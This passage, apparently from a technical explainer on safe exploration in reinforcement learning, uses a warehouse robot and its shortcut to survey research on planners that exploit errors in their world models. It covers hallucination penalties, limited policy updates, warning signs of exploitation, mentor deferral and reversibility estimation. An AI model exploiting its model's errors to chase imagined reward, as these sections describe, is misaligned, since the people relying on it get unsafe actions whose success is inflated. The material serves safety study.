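Starting near critical moments added 2.8 percentage points, and taking 1,000 of the 2,500 recordings from the new controller added 5. On a physical Franka arm, the complete system raised average success on three tasks from 51% to 80%, with 30 trials per task.

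Starting forecasts near critical moments requires no new recordings, but the existing recordings must include those moments. Because the robot has never driven past the rack, it has no image from just before a fall. Updating the model does require new recordings, which means running a controller that has so far succeeded mainly in the model's forecasts.

### Reducing the reward for unreliable rollouts

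Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the video model as it is and reduce the reward for doubtful rollouts. A separate network gives each short clip a hallucination score $h$ between 0 and 1, and the controller receives

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha h)\, R$$

instead of the original reward $R$. To train the scoring network, the researchers had the video model predict the results of recorded actions and compared the predictions with the real videos. The scores reflect differences in appearance, depth and movement, along with image quality.

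In a test on 50 clips, 18 of which people had labeled as hallucinated, the network's AUC was 0.94. Image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than guessing, so a sharp, convincing video is no evidence that its content is correct.

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the method succeeded on 63.7% of tasks in three LIBERO groups. WoVR, which uses the same kind of world model, reached 60.9% without its update step, and the original controller reached 48.7%. The gain was uneven across groups, with success rising from 69.2% to 77.2% in one but falling from 64.0% to 61.6% in another. A stronger penalty of $\alpha = 1$ would have raised success in the second group to 66.2%. On a physical robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

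The method needs no new real-world data while the controller trains. But the scoring network learned from recorded actions, so its score for an untried action is also an extrapolation. The discount is also mild, because with $\alpha = 0.3$ the controller still receives 70% of the reward for a completely hallucinated success.

Multiplying the reward by a discount for doubtful forecasts would be a mistake in an impact penalty, because the discount also shrinks negative rewards. If the model predicts a fallen rack and the reward is $-10$, a hallucination score of 1 changes it to $-7$, so the harm counts for less. A designer who wants caution should apply the discount only to the task reward and add a separate penalty for unreliable forecasts of harm.

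### Limiting how far the policy moves

A planner can exploit a model's errors most easily when it is free to choose behavior unlike anything in the data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the current policy almost never enters a certain region. Errors about that region barely affect the model's average accuracy, so training doesn't correct them. The model predicts a reward of 20 for a state in that region, though the true reward is negative, and a planner that uses this model goes to that state every time.

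One remedy is to change the policy only a little at each update. The ratio of each action's new probability to its old one must stay between $2 - C$ and $C$, where $C$ is a number between 1 and 2. With $C = 1.2$, an action that the agent takes 1% of the time needs at least 22 updates to pass 50%. The agent keeps gathering experience during those updates, so training may correct the model before the agent depends on it.

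Small updates also help when the model treats two situations as one. Suppose an action earns 2 points in the usual situation but loses 200 in another that occurs 1% of the time. For example, a rack might usually be empty but occasionally be overloaded. Always taking the action loses 0.02 points on average. But if the current policy rarely takes it, the two situations look alike in the data, and nothing trains the model to distinguish them.

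Delgrange and colleagues prove that in a finite world, updates of this kind never make the policy worse and eventually lead to the best one, as long as each update uses the actions' true advantages. They extend the analysis to learned models whose errors are small under the current policy. Their algorithm matched or beat strong existing methods on a standard set of Atari games.

The proof requires a starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The limit also keeps an action's probability at zero if it starts there, so a robot that never takes the shortcut will never begin to. If the robot meets the proof's condition, it will sooner or later take the shortcut and drive past the rack. Small updates make these drives rare at first, but even the first one can bring the rack down.

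The remedies differ most in the real-world data they need:

| Remedy | Reported effect | New real-world data |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lowest of several value estimates (Sims and colleagues) | Hopper score of 103.3 with true dynamics, compared with 31.6 for MOBILE | None |
| Ask which imagined event is more realistic (Bhamidipaty and colleagues) | 87.6% to 97.2% of transitions correct in 10 × 10 mazes | None, but 1,600 judgments |
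| Start rollouts near critical moments (Jiang and colleagues) | 79.7% to 82.5% success | None, if the records include such moments |
| Update the world model for the new controller (Jiang and colleagues) | 77.5% to 82.5% success | 1,000 recordings of the new controller |
| Reduce the reward for hallucinated clips (Chen and colleagues) | 60.9% to 63.7% success | None while the controller trains |
| Limit each policy update (Delgrange and colleagues) | As good as or better than strong methods on Atari games | Continuous |

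The effects come from different tests, so their sizes are not comparable, and none of these tests measured side effects.

### Signs of exploitation under way

The clearest sign that an agent is exploiting forecast errors is a predicted score that keeps improving while the real one does not. Before Jiang and colleagues updated their world model, success in the imagined videos continued to rise while success in the actual environment lagged behind. After the update, the gap narrowed. Developers can plot both scores during training and stop when the curves separate, as long as they have a simulator or can run real trials.

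Another check, which needs no trials, is to compare each value estimate with the largest discounted return possible. If an agent can earn at most 5 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, that limit is $5/(1 - 0.99) = 500$. The estimates of $10^{10}$ in the edge-of-reach experiments would have failed this check long before training ended. The same check works for the auxiliary values in an impact penalty.

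Developers can also keep one model out of the planning and use it only to check the planner's model. They compare the two models' impact forecasts first on randomly chosen actions, where the forecasts should agree on average, and then on the actions the planner selects. If the planner's model predicts an average impact of 2.5 for those actions and the independent model predicts 10, the planner is choosing actions whose impact its model underestimates.

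A related test is to vary the amount of search. When the planner considers 1,000 candidate plans instead of 100, the predicted impact of the best plan should fall somewhat, because the larger set probably contains a better plan. If the independent model's forecast for the chosen plan doesn't also fall, the apparent improvement is probably an error in the planner's model.

Tests that need no trials can't detect an error that both models share, so they can't replace information from outside the models, such as an inspection of the bolts.

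## Acting when no credible forecast is available

Sometimes the warehouse robot's models disagree about the shortcut, or agree only because none of them has relevant data. The robot still has to do something, and it has four options:

| Option | What speaks for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to familiar actions | Past results show roughly what to expect | The robot never learns whether the unfamiliar action is better |
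| Ask someone who knows | A person may know that the rack is bolted down | Answers cost time and attention, and may be wrong |
| Run a small, reversible test | It provides real evidence at low risk | The small version may not resemble the full action |
| Accept the risk | There is no delay | The first mistake may be permanent |

A familiar action is a sensible default when it is good enough. The long route earns 60 and the shortcut 75, so the robot gives up 15 per trip by being cautious. The loss is far greater when no familiar action fits the situation. Stopping when unsure does no harm in an empty aisle, but it may do serious harm if the robot is blocking a fire exit or carrying medicine that a patient needs. In those cases, the robot should forecast the harm of waiting and compare it with the harm of the alternatives. There may also be no time to ask a person for help. A car traveling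 at 30 meters per second covers 60 meters if its backup driver takes two seconds to react.

### The case against permanent caution

Ni and colleagues argue that offline reinforcement learning relies too heavily on pessimism. In their example with two slot machines, they trained agents on data from only the first, which pays out half the time, then let them play 100 rounds. An agent with a large enough penalty on uncertainty plays the first machine in every round, however good the second is.

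Their alternative is a Bayesian agent with no such penalty. It trains on many plausible models, some in which the second machine is better and some in which it is worse, and maximizes its average reward across them. Its choices can depend on what has happened so far, so it learns to try the second machine briefly and then settle on the better machine. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the second machine was worse, and much more when the second machine was better.

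Suppose the second machine pays out either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. An agent that always plays the first machine wins 50 rounds out of 100 on average. An agent that tries the second machine five times, and stays only if it pays out at least three times, wins about 69.

NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' method for more realistic tasks, trains 100 world models and simulates each future with one of them. It stops a rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. In most of the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Long rollouts make the agent less dependent on its estimate of the rewards after the rollout ends, which is often too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only about 8% after 256. When Ni and colleagues used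 a stricter cut-off that ended rollouts sooner, scores on 16 datasets fell almost to zero.

They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robots and grouped the results by the kind of data:

| Recorded data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality behavior | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY beat the previous best results on 7 datasets, although only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. On the 12 D4RL datasets of walking and running robots, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. On six maze datasets, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best competitor that used a world model.

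These results are good evidence against applying a strong penalty everywhere. On the 12 D4RL datasets, a small penalty barely changed NEUBAY's average score, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one narrow dataset of a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The warehouse robot's 400 nearly identical drives are also narrow data, the kind on which NEUBAY did worst.

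### When one trial is final

The slot-machine argument depends on the agent being able to go back to the first machine. If the first try instead commits it to the second machine for all 100 rounds, as in Heaven or Hell, the agent wins either 90 rounds or 10. The average is 50, which is no better than never trying the second machine. If the bad machine also destroys something worth 1,000, the average result of trying is −450.

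A Bayesian agent that knew all this would leave the second machine alone, because maximizing average reward does not require trying everything. But its models may leave out the disaster. If none of NEUBAY's 100 models predicts that the rack will fall, the average does not account for a fall. A penalty on disagreement between the models can miss the fall too, but it keeps the robot away if they disagree about anything else on the shortcut.

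NEUBAY's cut-off doesn't provide this protection. MOReL's hard stop sends the imagined robot to a state with a terrible reward, whereas NEUBAY simply ends the rollout and uses its value estimate for what would follow. If the cut-off comes just before the rack falls, the rollout contains no penalty for the fall.

A fall in the benchmarks also has no lasting consequences, because the simulated robot loses only the rest of its episode and starts the next one standing. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common practice in the field, but it isn't an option for a robot that must never knock over a rack. They suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

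### An agent that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that always plans for the worst plausible case but can let a mentor choose its next action. The mentor may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of every world model in a very large collection.
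2. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst-case result among the models it kept.
4. It draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
5. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's result beats its own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case result is zero. Otherwise, it acts on its own policy.

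If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, the third step chooses

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

In the earlier example of a rack that is bolted (90%), loose (8%) or badly damaged (2%), an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ plans for a bolted or loose rack, and one with $\beta = 0.99$ also plans for a badly damaged one.

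The main guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. For an event $E$, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E \, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world model $\mu$. To explain $c_E$, Cohen and Hutter pair the true model with a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, after which the twin predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so the twin's probability remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin. Any plan that would immediately cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds a better plan or defers.

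This works without anyone describing $E$ in advance. An engineer had to add a falling rack to the five-model ensemble by hand, but Cohen and Hutter's collection already contains a pessimistic twin for every event of a certain computational complexity. However, the required pessimism can be extreme. If $c_E$ is 0.01 and the true model has a prior probability of 0.001, holding the risk to 5% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999995. If the agent first watches the mentor until the true model's probability reaches 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.99975 is enough.

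The guarantee doesn't distinguish harmful events from harmless ones. The first drive into any new aisle is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent may leave it to the mentor. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm the mentor causes. The proof assumes that the collections contain the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive minimum.

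Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time. But they give no limit on how many times the agent must ask for help before it does as well as the mentor. A bigger obstacle is that the computation is feasible only for very simple collections of models. The agent therefore can't be used in a warehouse robot, but it is a standard for practical methods to approximate.

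### How many questions are enough

Asking for help does not by itself guarantee that an agent avoids catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help at a rate falling toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof uses many kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, and learning the safe action for one kind doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, two possible actions, and a million decisions spread evenly among the kinds. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation, and half its guesses are wrong. It therefore makes about 450,000 wrong decisions, and its chance of avoiding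 catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

An agent can do better if a mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a small risk, proportional to the difference between the situations, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples. Their agent asks for help unless the mentor has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Under these assumptions, as the number of decisions grows, the agent's rate of asking approaches zero, and so does the total risk of catastrophe it adds to the mentor's.

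In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this result to agents that must also earn a high reward. For $T$ decisions in situations described by $n$ numbers, their limit on the number of questions grows like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Ignoring constants, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million decisions if one number is enough to describe the situation, and about 534,000 if ten are needed. A camera image consists of many thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is useful in practice only if a much shorter description captures what matters.

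The description must also reflect differences in danger. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs a description that treats the two spots as very different. The description must also treat a rack that is short of its tipping point as very different from one that is past it.

The agent's choice of question also matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognize a dangerous plan, even one they would never carry out themselves. Asking "What would you do here?" can therefore be safer than asking "Is my plan all right?" For the rack, the best question may be a factual one, such as whether somebody has checked the bolts.

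Developers can reduce how much people have to intervene. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand while an operator stood by with a foot pedal to take control. Their world model learned to predict when the operator would take over, and the robot learned to avoid those situations. On a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the robot's steps near the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a similar method without the world model. Without help, the robot succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the other method. Each result comes from one training run with one operator, who still had to watch for trouble. The model could learn only about dangers that the operator noticed.

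### Learning which actions a robot can undo

If the robot could tell which actions are reversible, it could try those freely and ask only about the rest. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of eventually returning to the original state. The paper estimates this from the order of events. For example, a broken vase never becomes whole again, so if a vase is whole in one recorded state and broken in another, the whole one came first. A network predicts which of two recorded states came first. If it assigns one order a very high probability, the change from the earlier state to the later one is probably hard to undo.

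This signal doesn't require anyone to label harmful events. In a small simulated world called Turf, an agent could reach its goal along a stone path or ruin grass by walking across it. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained the network on recordings of random behavior and used it to reject actions that looked irreversible. The agent then ruined no grass while learning to reach the goal, although it learned more slowly. However, collecting the recordings still damages grass, because an agent that moves at random will walk on it.

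The network can also treat a pattern in the robot's behavior as a physical limit. If a robot always drives from the storage area to the packing station and the records omit the return trip, the drive looks irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by learning from agents whose behavior changes and includes some randomness, but the 400 drives contain neither change nor randomness.

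*Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies two further weaknesses. Comparing only events that are close together in time can miss slow ways to undo an action, and a single threshold for reversibility may not suit every situation. Its method continually estimates whether the agent can return to an earlier state within a chosen number of steps, and adds a way to roll back mistakes. Rollback is practical for software with saved copies, but it can't restore a collapsed warehouse rack.

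Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out that the order of events can't show whether a robot is able to pick up an object lying motionless on the floor. The object's successive states are identical, so the sequence looks the same forward and backward in either case. The researchers built simulated tasks in which they could save any state and search for a way back. They then trained a safety program that takes over when return looks unlikely.

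In one task, an agent had to pass a trap that pulled harder than the agent could push. The safety program reduced the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero when the trap was small, from 85% to 21% when it was medium-sized, and only from 89% to 88% when it was larger. A version with perfect information about which states were recoverable avoided the trap every time.

In another task, a robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table. The program predicted falls accurately, with an AUC of 0.98 in the hardest setting, but the cube still fell off the table in 95% of runs. Perfect knowledge didn't help either, because the cube was already sliding and the arm couldn't get in front of it. A robot therefore has to judge reversibility before it starts an action.

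*When to Ask for Help* (2022) combines the two approaches with a classifier that checks whether the robot's current state is irreversible. This can help a stuck robot call for assistance, but because the classifier checks only the current state, it can't warn the robot before a rack falls.

Whether an action is reversible also does not determine whether it is harmless. Delivering a parcel may be hard to undo but completely harmless. A robot that blocks a fire exit for ten minutes can back out, but it cannot undo the delay it caused.

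### When a small test says something about the full action

A small test is informative if the possible explanations predict different results. For example, an engineer could push gently on the base of the rack. A bolted rack stays still and a loose one shifts by a few millimeters, so the push helps tell them apart even though it is far too weak to topple a sound rack.

A load test is different because holding a light load is only weak evidence that a floor will hold a heavy one. Suppose the shortcut crosses a floor panel whose breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. The loaded robot weighs 400 kilograms, so the panel has a 40% chance of breaking under it. If the panel holds 100 kilograms in a test, the chance falls only to 33%, because the test rules out only breaking points below 100 kilograms. If it holds 300 kilograms, the chance falls to 14%, and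 if it holds 390, to about 1.6%.

But a test with 390 kilograms has a 39% chance of breaking the panel. If the load is raised gradually, a weak panel may break during the test rather than under the robot, but the panel doesn't get stronger. Breaking during the test is better if it does less harm, for instance because the robot stays clear and someone has put supports under the panel. If the panel holds 500 kilograms under those conditions, and the test does not weaken it, the robot can cross.

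Measuring how far the panel bends may not show what load would break it. If it bends 1 mm under 100 kilograms and 2 mm under 200, a straight line predicts 4 mm under 400, but the panel could break before reaching that load. Shaik and Venkataraman's simulations include a wire that stays bent once it passes a limit and a cloth that tears when stretched too far. A gentle pull on either may show how stiff it is but not where its limit is.

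A more useful test measures something that changes before the damage becomes serious. If the panel stays slightly bent after someone removes a small load, it may be near its limit. The absence of this warning sign is reassuring only for materials that normally show it before they fail.

### A procedure for deciding

A designer can combine these considerations as follows:

1. Choose the best familiar alternative, including waiting, and estimate what it costs. Count any harm from the delay.
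2. Find out who could undo the unfamiliar action, how long that would take and what it would cost. Don't rely only on the world model that made the doubtful forecast. If the robot can undo the action quickly and cheaply, and nothing serious can happen in the meantime, it can try it.
3. Describe the largest plausible harm. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, such as injury to a person, the robot must not act on its own.
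4. Look for a small test whose result would differ between the possible explanations. Include the risk of the test itself.
5. Compare the options under each explanation that nobody has ruled out, and then on average.

Suppose a fallen rack costs 1,000 and cannot injure anyone. As before, a loose rack has a 30% chance of falling if the robot takes the shortcut, and a damaged one has a 90% chance. A push test costs 2 but has a 5% chance of toppling a damaged rack. An inspection costs 5 for the inspector's time and 3 for the delay. Both the test and the inspection reliably show whether the rack is secure, and the robot takes the long route if it isn't.

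| Option | Bolted rack (90%) | Loose rack (8%) | Damaged rack (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | 75 | −225 | −825 | 33 |
| Take the long route | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Push the rack first | 73 | 58 | 8 | 70.5 |
| Ask for an inspection | 67 | 52 | 52 | 65.5 |

The push test has the best average, but that average depends on probabilities that may be little more than guesses. The inspection does better if the chance of a damaged rack is above 12% and the chance of a bolted one is lower by the same amount. A designer who can't rule that out should ask for the inspection. It can lose at most 8 compared with the long route. If the robot will make the trip 20 times and the rack turns out to be secure, a single inspection gains 292.

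A long delay changes the decision. Suppose something blocks the long route, an undelivered bin is worth nothing, and waiting for the inspector subtracts 50 because the contents are urgent. With the original probabilities, the average value is now 12.5 for the inspection, 33 for the shortcut and 64.5 for the push test, so the push test is the best choice, provided nobody is standing near the rack.
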